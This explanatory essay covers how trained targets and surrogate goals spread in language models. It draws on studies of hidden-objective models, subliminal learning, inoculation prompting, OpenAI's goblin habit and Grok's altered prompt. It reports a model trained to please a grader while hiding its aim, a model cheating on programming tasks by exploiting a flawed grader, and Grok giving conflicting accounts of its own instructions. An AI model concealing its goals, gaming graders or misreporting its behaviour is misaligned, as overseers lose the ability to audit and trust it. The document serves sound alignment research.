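Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to please a grader with made-up biases. In the best-known example, it adds chocolate to recipes because the grader supposedly likes chocolate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version based on Llama 3.3 70B that also learned to hide what it was doing. The chocolate is an intrusion, since the user didn't ask for it, but a limited one, because the model needs a recipe to put it in. The model also withstood attempts to uncover its aim through conversation, which would be surprising if it talked about chocolate all the time. This is only weak evidence that the chocolate is confined to recipes, because Anthropic had also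 trained the model never to admit its aim.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model, told to love owls, produce sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same original model trained on those numbers and developed a preference for owls, though the data never mentioned them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, though some numerical results differed.

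The usual test is a set of direct questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the student answers "owl" more often than before, it favors owls more. The test doesn't measure whether owls turn up in the student's recipes, because every question asks about animals.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with steering vectors. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one main direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Adding the student's average shift to the original model made it name the animal more often. Removing the shift from the student removed more than half of the effect, so something else may cause a substantial part of it. Steering also predicted failures. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, it didn't make the original model name the animal, and the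 student didn't learn the preference either.

However, Blank and colleagues averaged over prompts from the training data, while *m* is an average over unrelated inputs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this choice matters a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using a system prompt that identified the model as Qwen, identified it as ChatGPT, or was empty. They then asked about animals with the same prompt or a different one. The table gives the percentage of answers that mention wolves, at the LoRA rank that worked best for each training prompt.

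| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

The student mentioned wolves in almost every answer with the ChatGPT prompt, but almost never with the Qwen prompt. Where the training and test prompts differ, the figures within each column are close together and probably reflect the model's usual rate with that prompt. In the formula's terms, the shift toward wolves was mostly in *r*(*x*), and the training prompt triggered it.

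When Nief and colleagues turned on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect for cats and eagles remained. The effect nearly disappeared when they turned it on everywhere except at that word. Nobody had designed this restriction, but the word was in every training example, so a change tied to it was enough to fit the data.

A very strong trained preference can therefore be absent in a different context. But in both studies, subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, so it may be a poor guide to how companies would install a target on purpose. The context was also an accident of the training format, whereas a developer would want the target to respond to the meaning of a situation.

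### Keeping a target in its proper context

The simplest way to weaken a constant trace is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents designed to teach a model false facts and added ordinary web text. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic without details. With 80,000, the trace had almost no effect on steered answers beyond the usual baseline.

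In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in 4,000 web texts was enough to bring the trace down to baseline, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. This trade-off was much milder in the other two small models tested. So it seems possible to keep most of a target while losing most of its constant trace, at least in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The experiment measured belief in facts, and a goal might behave differently.

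In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 14 behaviors, one of their training methods mixed 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior with 3,000 ordinary ones, meant to keep the model normal on most inputs. Some behaviors, such as flattery, were meant to appear in many answers. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, were meant for one situation.

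An auditing agent that could only chat with the models reliably found flattery in ordinary answers but rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic staff, as one would expect if the training had confined that treatment to its context. The team mainly measured how often each behavior appeared in situations designed to bring it out, so those measurements don't give a rate for other situations.

Random conversations may miss the cases where a target is most likely to spill over. Contrastive examples address this by showing the model when not to express the target. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive examples in six setups, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each setup, most of the training examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French answers written in capital letters. The aim was to suppress the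 unwanted trait, which is much the same problem as making a target appear only in certain contexts.

They built on inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to each training prompt and leaves that request out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish, with a system prompt telling it to always speak Spanish. When that prompt was removed after training, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. In terms of the formula, the prompt already produces the Spanish, so training doesn't have to build as much of it into *m*.

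Dymkiewicz and colleagues kept this prompt for most examples but took out the 5% that were free of the unwanted trait. They paired these clean examples with many different prompts that didn't ask for the trait, and repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. In all six setups, the trait leaked into other contexts less than with standard inoculation. Three details seem useful for anyone installing a target:

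- Repeating a small clean set worked about as well as having 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition.
- Varied prompts reduced leakage more than a single neutral prompt did. For a trait of writing poetically, the single prompt even made leakage worse than with standard inoculation.
- Mistakes in one direction mattered much more. Leakage rose substantially when examples with the trait got into the clean set, but hardly changed when clean examples ended up among the others.

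Such training doesn't create a sharp boundary. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that learned bad behavior under prompts containing an invented quarantine word. Prompts resembling the training prompts raised the rate of bad behavior. The behavior often appeared even when the prompt negated the training instruction or replaced the invented word with English synonyms, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs. The model seems to have learned to respond to the wording more than the meaning. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a prompt telling a model that it writes insecure code could bring back broad misalignment, although the training had never used that prompt.

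The most direct evidence on surrogate goals comes from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wanted a model to treat a threat to burn money like a threat to harm the person it represents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on three kinds of threat:

- In an ordinary threat, someone might offer to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless its owner pays. The model had to respond as it had before the training.
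- In a surrogate threat, the same person would burn their own money instead. The model had to give in as often as it had to the ordinary threat.
- In a pointless threat, the person might spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to refuse.

The pointless threats are contrastive examples. Without them, the model could have learned to give in to any threat. Training used 69 of the 101 scenarios, and testing used the other 32. On new scenarios, the fine-tuned models responded to surrogate threats much as the original model had responded to ordinary threats, and they generally did well on pointless threats. Scores on tests of general ability changed little or not at all.

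The researchers also tested whether the models now cared about burning money when nobody was making a threat. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning. Fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability that a model would do so by about 9 percentage points. When the surrogate goal came only from a prompt and the model reasoned step by step, the probability changed by a little over 5 points. In a third method, the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then responds without seeing the original. This changed the probability by at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model.

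A change of 9 points is a real side effect, but it is small compared with that of Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in response to most requests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios were all about burning money and the models only had to choose an action. The training also left out the kind of situation in which the side effect appeared. All three kinds of training example were threats, so the model couldn't learn from them how to behave when money burns for some other reason. Adding such cases to the training data might reduce the side effect, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not test this.

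## Unwanted recurring concepts in deployed chatbots

Anthropic deliberately made Golden Gate Claude keep returning to one subject, but chatbots in ordinary use have also brought up subjects their users hadn't asked about. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, which the company traced to a reward in training. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, raised a conspiracy theory in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed a changed instruction.

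### How a reward for one personality led to goblins

Most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's mentions of goblins comes from OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

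The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Mentions of the creatures were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. The passages OpenAI published from Nerdy's system prompt describe a "playful and wise AI mentor" and instruct the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but do not mention goblins.

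OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt this personality. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a reward signal scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

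OpenAI did not publish the size of this advantage or explain why the reward favored creatures. Even a small advantage can add up over many rounds of training if the model sometimes writes the word on its own. ChatGPT evidently did, since Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that by April 2026 some users had been noticing its mentions of creatures for at least a year. Those mentions began well before GPT-5.1, so the reward probably amplified an existing habit.

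OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also described a feedback loop in which it reused some of the model's answers, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples for the model to imitate in fine-tuning. This made the model more likely to mention goblins in later answers. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

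OpenAI directly measured that the reward gave higher scores to answers mentioning creatures, but it inferred the spread to other prompts from the parallel growth in mentions. It did not report training a model without the reward, or without the reused answers, to see how often the model would still mention goblins.

### How the habit could spread and stay concentrated

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other personalities together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions. Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives the ratio of the two rates:

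(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Goblins were thus about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. If OpenAI counted each response containing the word as one mention, at most 1 in 78 of all other responses (1.3%) mentioned goblins, because the Nerdy rate cannot exceed 100%. The actual share was probably far lower. If OpenAI counted repeated uses within a response separately, the limit is higher.

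The factor of 78 may understate how concentrated the intrusions were under Nerdy, because some users ask about goblins, for example in fantasy games. If half of the mentions outside Nerdy were responses to such users, and Nerdy users asked about goblins equally often, unprompted mentions would have been about 155 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI's finding of similar relative growth is consistent with such a large gap, because growth by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, suppose mentions per 10,000 responses triple from 78 to 234 under Nerdy and from 1 to 3 elsewhere. Both rates have grown by 200% and the ratio is still 78, but the rate under Nerdy has risen by 156 and the rate elsewhere by only 2.

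A constant push toward goblins would produce growth of this kind. Adding a fixed amount to the log odds of a small probability multiplies that probability by about the same factor, whatever its starting level. Adding 1.1, for example, roughly triples it. The Nerdy prompt would set a higher starting level, and training would multiply every level by the same factor. OpenAI published no activation measurements that could confirm this.

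In ChatGPT itself, however, growth was far from equal. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of how goblin mentions changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | New level as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

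If the factor of 78 applies to GPT-5.4 and the Default personality is typical of the rest, GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often under Nerdy as under the other personalities. Most of the concentration would then have arisen between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A push toward goblins that is the same under every personality cannot explain this, or why mentions fell under Efficient and Professional.

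The two sets of figures measure different things, so both can be right. OpenAI found the similar growth in samples it took during training, while the chart compares released products, which also reflect everything else the company changed between versions. Training for an efficient or professional style may have discouraged goblins. The order of the personalities also suggests that the habit spread most easily to styles similar to Nerdy. OpenAI has not released the data needed to check either idea.

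### Goblins in a controlled experiment

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the goblin case in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models on answers written to include the word "goblin", using one fixed system prompt per training run, and then counted mentions of goblins under other system prompts.

The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread to other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and in 50.5% with others. After training with a prompt called Playful Mentor, a name that would also suit OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, Llama mentioned goblins mostly with that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than its average with others.

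Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They propose that this persona still influences the model when a prompt asks for a different character. Training with a prompt close to the default would then change something that all characters share. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their values without a system prompt. Across 15 prompts and four trained behaviors, the farther a prompt moved the activations, the more confined the trained habit tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

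This confinement could disappear if a model had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. A second round of goblin training with a special prompt then affected nearly all contexts, and the gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Similarly, once goblins were in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data, the effects of further rewards under the Nerdy prompt may have spread more easily. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used imitation instead of rewards and far more goblins than ChatGPT ever produced.

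Zhao and colleagues could also mostly confine the habit to the training prompt by penalizing changes to the model's answers when it had no system prompt. With this penalty, Llama mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt but in only 6.1% under other prompts. Mixing the original model's ordinary answers into the training data worked about as well.

A similar penalty had a different effect in a reinforcement learning experiment. Qwen had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting a flawed grader. Without the penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of answers with the training prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, cheating nearly disappeared everywhere, including with the training prompt. Developers want cheating to disappear, but a developer who used the same penalty to confine a surrogate goal would have to check that the model still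 had the goal.

### The remedies and what followed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses dropped. The drop did not require a change to the model. If the responses that would have used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the average rate for other responses, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Mentions of creatures rose again with that model, even though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had encouraged it.

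OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex not to talk about goblins, other listed creatures or animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction appeared twice. PC Gamer called it a band-aid, which seems fair because it didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that let users remove the instruction.

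Users kept finding goblins in ChatGPT's responses. *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (TidBITS, 5 May 2026) described a long conversation about a presentation, in which ChatGPT called the conversion of PowerPoint files "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The remark is odd but still relevant to file conversion, whereas Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe stopped working as a recipe.

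Simple tests mostly missed the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, tested five GPT models by asking each one ten times what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. The post took these results as evidence that reward training was not the cause. But if a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. The other questions asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor. One commenter, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humor and then praised its goblins, reported getting goblins and tiny hats "every other turn".

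The same author asked the models whether goblins were good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt, which included an instruction to avoid the subject. One-word answers are weak evidence of what a model favors, but these give no reason to think GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins because it liked them.

*The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, another LessWrong post, compares the case to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The comparison fits the training process, which optimized for a flawed reward and produced creature metaphors. It fits the model less well, because nobody has reported a GPT model planning or giving anything up to mention goblins. The post notes that the catastrophic version of the thought experiment adds autonomous goals and the pursuit of resources.

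OpenAI does not seem to have published goblin counts for any model after GPT-5.5. Such counts would be the best available test of its explanation, because later models could be trained from the start without the reward and on filtered data.

Users have since noticed other habits, such as swearing. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that ChatGPT swore unprompted in a casual chat about a television series. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject for the evaluation company Vals: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." If so, swearing also depends strongly on context, in this case a failing task rather than a playful style.

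### Grok and the unauthorized instruction

On 14 May 2025, Grok, which replies to users who tag its account on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, with many users who had asked about something else. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. The episode lasted a few hours. In *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, Wiggers (2025) reported dozens of affected posts.

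According to xAI, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that, according to xAI, the change had bypassed the company's review process and xAI had since reversed it. The company also promised round-the-clock monitoring and put its system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February.

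Grok's replies were public, so reporters could confirm the intrusions themselves, but they had to rely on xAI for the cause. In its statement, xAI described the instruction without quoting it. The company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

Without the wording of Grok's instruction, it is hard to know why the topic came up in replies about baseball. An instruction that doesn't limit when it applies can affect any answer. OpenAI's goblin instruction contained such a limit, but Grok's may not have.

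Grok gave conflicting accounts of its behavior. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to Space Daily. When the broadcaster CNBC asked, it denied that anyone had programmed it to do so, eWeek reported. Grok could in principle have read the instruction in its prompt, whereas Golden Gate Claude had no text about its clamp to read. If xAI had already removed the instruction when CNBC asked, Grok could no longer have read it. Either answer could also have been a plausible guess, so the first is only weak evidence for xAI's explanation.

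### Reward, instruction and steering compared

| | Golden Gate Claude | Goblins in OpenAI's models | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A clamp on one feature | A reward in training, then reuse of the model's answers | A changed system prompt, according to xAI |
| Frequency | Most answers, according to Anthropic | Probably below 1.3% of responses outside Nerdy, with GPT-5.4 | Dozens of posts in a few hours, with no known rate |
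| Dependence on context | Little | Strong, with most mentions in a playful style | Apparently little |
| Removal | Switch off the clamp | Change the rewards and data, then train a new model | Restore the old prompt |

The goblin habit was harder to remove than the other two because it was in the model's weights and in the training data for the next model. OpenAI could reduce it quickly by retiring a personality or adding an instruction, but could not simply switch it off.

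The difference in frequency is harder to interpret. Training by reward produced the least intrusive and most context-dependent of the three habits. But the reward only favored creature metaphors, while Anthropic chose a clamp strong enough to make the bridge appear almost everywhere. A stronger or less specific reward might have put goblins in most answers, and a weaker clamp might have gone unnoticed.

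Companies also test their models before release. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company would be unlikely to release a model that mentioned goblins in most answers without addressing the problem. The trained habits that reach the public are therefore likely to be mild, which makes them weak evidence of how intrusive a trained target can become.

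The public also learns only about habits that someone notices and a company chooses to explain. OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins because one researcher happened to have seen a few. A habit of steering conversations toward thrift or punctuality would be much harder to notice, because those subjects fit into many answers and have no single odd word to count.

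## Whether a strong goal must also be a constant preoccupation

riceissa asked Golden Gate Claude why it was obsessed with the bridge. When we call a person obsessed with something, we usually mean that it keeps coming to mind, that they are fond of it, and that they would give up a lot for it. These can be called salience, liking and valuing, and they often come apart. A tune you can't stand may stay in your head all day. You may like a restaurant without being willing to cross town for it. Most parents would give up almost anything to keep their children safe, but can fill in a tax return without thinking about them.

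The transcripts show that the bridge was extremely salient to the model. They also contain some signs that the model liked it, such as its remark that the bridge fascinated it. But people tend to write about the bridge with admiration, so a model that keeps writing about it would probably sound fond of it anyway. The transcripts contain hardly any evidence about whether the model valued the bridge, and a surrogate goal has to be valued.

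### Desire and attention

Philosophers disagree about how closely wanting something is tied to thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action instead. In the theory's simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This counts too many things as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering, but she doesn't want to stutter. A common fix is to define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes would bring it about.

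Golden Gate Claude's mentions of the bridge look more like the stutter. The clamp made bridge words more likely at every token, whatever the user had asked for. If the model had wanted, in the repaired sense, to talk about the bridge, it should also have been flexible about how. It might, for example, have left the bridge out of one reply in exchange for a long conversation about it later, though nobody seems to have tested this.

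The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) described a kind of desire that is much closer to preoccupation. A person desires something in this "directed-attention" sense if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favorable light, so that their attention keeps returning to apparent reasons for it. Golden Gate Claude comes fairly close to this description but may still fall short, because apparent reasons have to be reasons for something, such as visiting the bridge or protecting it. The advice to spend $10 on the toll might qualify, but mentioning fog in a pretzel recipe doesn't give a reason to do anything.

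For surrogate goals, the more important question is whether a desire can be strong without recurring thoughts. Scanlon's account leaves this open because it gives only a sufficient condition for desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the account may suit occurrent desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, better than standing desires, which are not. Its example of a standing desire is Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but has the desire "in the back of his mind" most of that time. One could extend the attention-based theory to Ben by saying that he is disposed to have his attention drawn to reasons for getting skates. But then even a very strong desire would only require him to notice skates when they are relevant, such as when he walks past a sports shop.

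Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to form one. Their opponents argue that standing desires help explain what people notice and enjoy. If a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's eye, it is natural to say that she already wanted to know what tea was available. This dispute matters little for the design of an AI system, because both sides accept that something persists in Nora while she is thinking about other things. A developer could try to install that in the system, whether or not it counts as a desire.

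Attention is also a poor measure of how strong a desire is. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who is more inclined to help a child when wide awake than when sleepy, but cares just as much about the child's welfare either way. It says the same goes for attention. Theories that reduce desire to one observable sign have trouble with such fluctuations. On holistic theories, a desire consists in having enough of a cluster of typical features, so a strong desire can have a weak effect on attention.

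### How the weight of a goal affects choices

Decision theory makes the distinction between strength and preoccupation more exact. Suppose an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) + λ*S*(*a*),

where *V* measures how well the action serves the agent's ordinary goals, *S* measures how well it serves an added goal, and λ is the weight of the added goal. The agent prefers *a* to *b* if

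[*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)] + λ[*S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*)] > 0.

The weight λ affects the choice only through λ times the difference in *S* between the two actions. If both actions serve the added goal equally well, that difference is zero, and λ has no effect however large it is. If one action is better for the added goal but worse for the ordinary ones, it is chosen once λ exceeds the loss in *V* divided by the gain in *S*.

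| Loss in *V* | Gain in *S* | Weight above which the added goal decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None, however large |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Anything above 0 | 0 |

An agent could therefore have an extremely strong goal for years without anyone noticing, if its ordinary actions don't affect that goal. But the table also supports the opposite worry, because real agents are uncertain about the consequences of their actions. *S* therefore has to be an expected value, and few actions have exactly zero effect on the probability of anything. As the weight grows, smaller effects are enough to override the agent's ordinary goals.

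Thinking is also an action. Looking for ways to promote *S* takes time, which lowers *V* somewhat, so it is worthwhile only if λ times the expected gain in *S* is larger than that loss. A strong goal can therefore cause preoccupation when a search is likely to turn something up. The night before a flight, you need your passport just as much when it is in the drawer as when it is missing, but it preoccupies you only when it is missing.

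This is how an ideal maximizer would behave, but nobody builds language models to be ideal maximizers. A trained model could be preoccupied with a goal for reasons not included in the formula, such as the constant shift that narrow fine-tuning often causes in its activations.

### Testing whether the bridge mattered to the model

To apply the formula to Golden Gate Claude, one has to decide what *S* is. On most theories, desires are for states of affairs, not for objects such as a bridge. The model might have valued the bridge being mentioned, visited or kept in good repair, and each would lead to different choices.

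The toll recommendation is the best-known example of something like a choice. But the user in Anthropic's example asked an open question and didn't mention any better use for the $10, so recommending the bridge meant giving up almost nothing. This case belongs in the last row of the table, where any positive weight is enough. Salience alone would also explain the answer, since the bridge was likely to come up first.

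The pretzel recipe is more interesting because the model's answer got worse. If *S* is the number of mentions, one could say that the model traded answer quality for mentions. But the same text would result if bridge words had become more likely at each token, without the model weighing mentions against quality.

Evidence from stronger steering slightly favors the simpler explanation. In an agent that maximizes *V* + λ*S*, a larger weight can never lead to less *S*. Suppose *a* is the best action at weight λ and *b* is the best at a larger weight λ′. Then

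*V*(*a*) + λ*S*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*b*) + λ*S*(*b*) and *V*(*b*) + λ′*S*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*a*) + λ′*S*(*a*).

Adding the two inequalities and canceling gives (λ′ − λ)(*S*(*b*) − *S*(*a*)) ≥ 0, so *S*(*b*) is at least as large as *S*(*a*). But in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, mentions of the tower declined at high strengths because the model wrote strings of the letter E instead. So steering strength can't be only the weight of a goal to mention the tower. It might still include such a weight, because strong steering also damages a model's ability to carry out any choice.

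Much better evidence would come from a trade-off test, in which the model could help the bridge only by giving up something the ordinary model cares about, such as a correct answer. The sacrifice would grow until the model stopped choosing to help. The most revealing choices would be those in which mentioning the bridge harms it. Suppose the model is told that a bridge repair fund will receive $1,000 if its next answer doesn't name the bridge. A model that valued the bridge's upkeep would try not to name it, while a model in which the bridge was merely salient would have no such reason to hold back and would probably name it. The model also failed to avoid mentioning the bridge in riceissa's game, but there its silence wouldn't have helped the bridge. Failing the repair fund test would still be somewhat ambiguous, since the model might want to keep quiet and be unable to.

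Nobody seems to have published a trade-off test of Golden Gate Claude, but researchers have run such tests on other models. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as waiting or pain, and defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model accepts half the time. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude started to accept at €1 to €5, while GPT-4o required almost €150 and Mixtral always refused. Some models also turned down money that came with no waiting time, often explaining that the offer seemed suspicious. A refusal in such a test may therefore reflect distrust of the offer more than the value of what the model would give up.

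*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) lists many combinations of model and scenario with no trade-off, including scenarios about shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. In several of these combinations, the measured change in behavior was zero. By itself, a result like this is hard to interpret, because the model may give no weight to the thing at stake, or so much weight that none of the offers was large enough.

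The test that would best suit Golden Gate Claude comes from research on AI welfare. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first looked for topics a model keeps returning to, which they call conversational attractors. When they asked Claude Opus 4 what it would most like to talk about if it could choose anything, "consciousness" came up 74 times in 100 answers. They then let models explore four virtual rooms containing letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favorite topics, and those in the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model.

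In one condition, entering the favorite room cost 20 coins and entering the room with criticism cost 2, out of a budget of 200. In another, entering the favorite room earned the model 2 coins and entering the room with criticism earned it 20. The design identifies what is salient to a model, then measures what the model will give up for it. Across conditions, Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between stated preferences and behavior, which were clearer in some models than in others. With Golden Gate Claude, they could have filled the expensive room with letters about the bridge. The results would be meaningful only if the model also cared about coins, since otherwise spending them would not be a sacrifice.

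### Steering that changes choices

Even if the bridge clamp created no goal, other kinds of steering can change what a model chooses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer Anthropic model. They described 64 activities, asked the model which it would prefer in every pair, and converted the answers into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. They then repeated the questions while steering with emotion vectors only on the tokens that described half of the activities.

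The vector for "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the vector for "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was tied with another would be chosen over it 77% of the time after gaining 212 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted the model's preferences beforehand.

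These shifts were small relative to the range of scores without steering, which ran from 521 to 2,885. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, for example, and explaining scientific concepts scored 2,395. A shift of 212 points would usually change which of two activities was preferred only if their scores were already fairly close. In the formula, steering added a moderate amount to one side of the comparison.

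Part of the shift may also come from confusion. When the team steered the description of the fraud at 0.3 times the typical activation size and asked what it was like, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. If the model no longer registers what an option involves, picking it doesn't show that the model values it more. The experiment also measured only which letter the model would pick when asked for a preference, and the model didn't have to do the activity or give anything up for it.

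*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a real choice, because its models picked one of two tasks and then carried it out. The team trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict these choices from a model's activations. They then steered Gemma 3 27B by adding the probe's direction to the activations on the first task's tokens and subtracting it on the second's. When the added vector was only 0.06 times the typical activation size, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

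Louapre needed a push of about half the typical activation size, roughly eight times as large, to make a smaller model start mentioning the Eiffel Tower. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a push can evidently reverse a model's choices even when it is far weaker than the one Louapre needed to cause an obsession.

Gilg and colleagues distinguish evaluative representations from descriptive ones. A model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. Their direction behaved like an evaluative one. By default, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower on it than harmless ones, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. A probe based on a separate model that only encodes the text did not show this reversal. The bridge feature responds to text about the bridge and pictures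 of it, and nothing suggests that it tracks what the model favors. Amplifying it may therefore affect the model's descriptive representations more than its evaluative ones.

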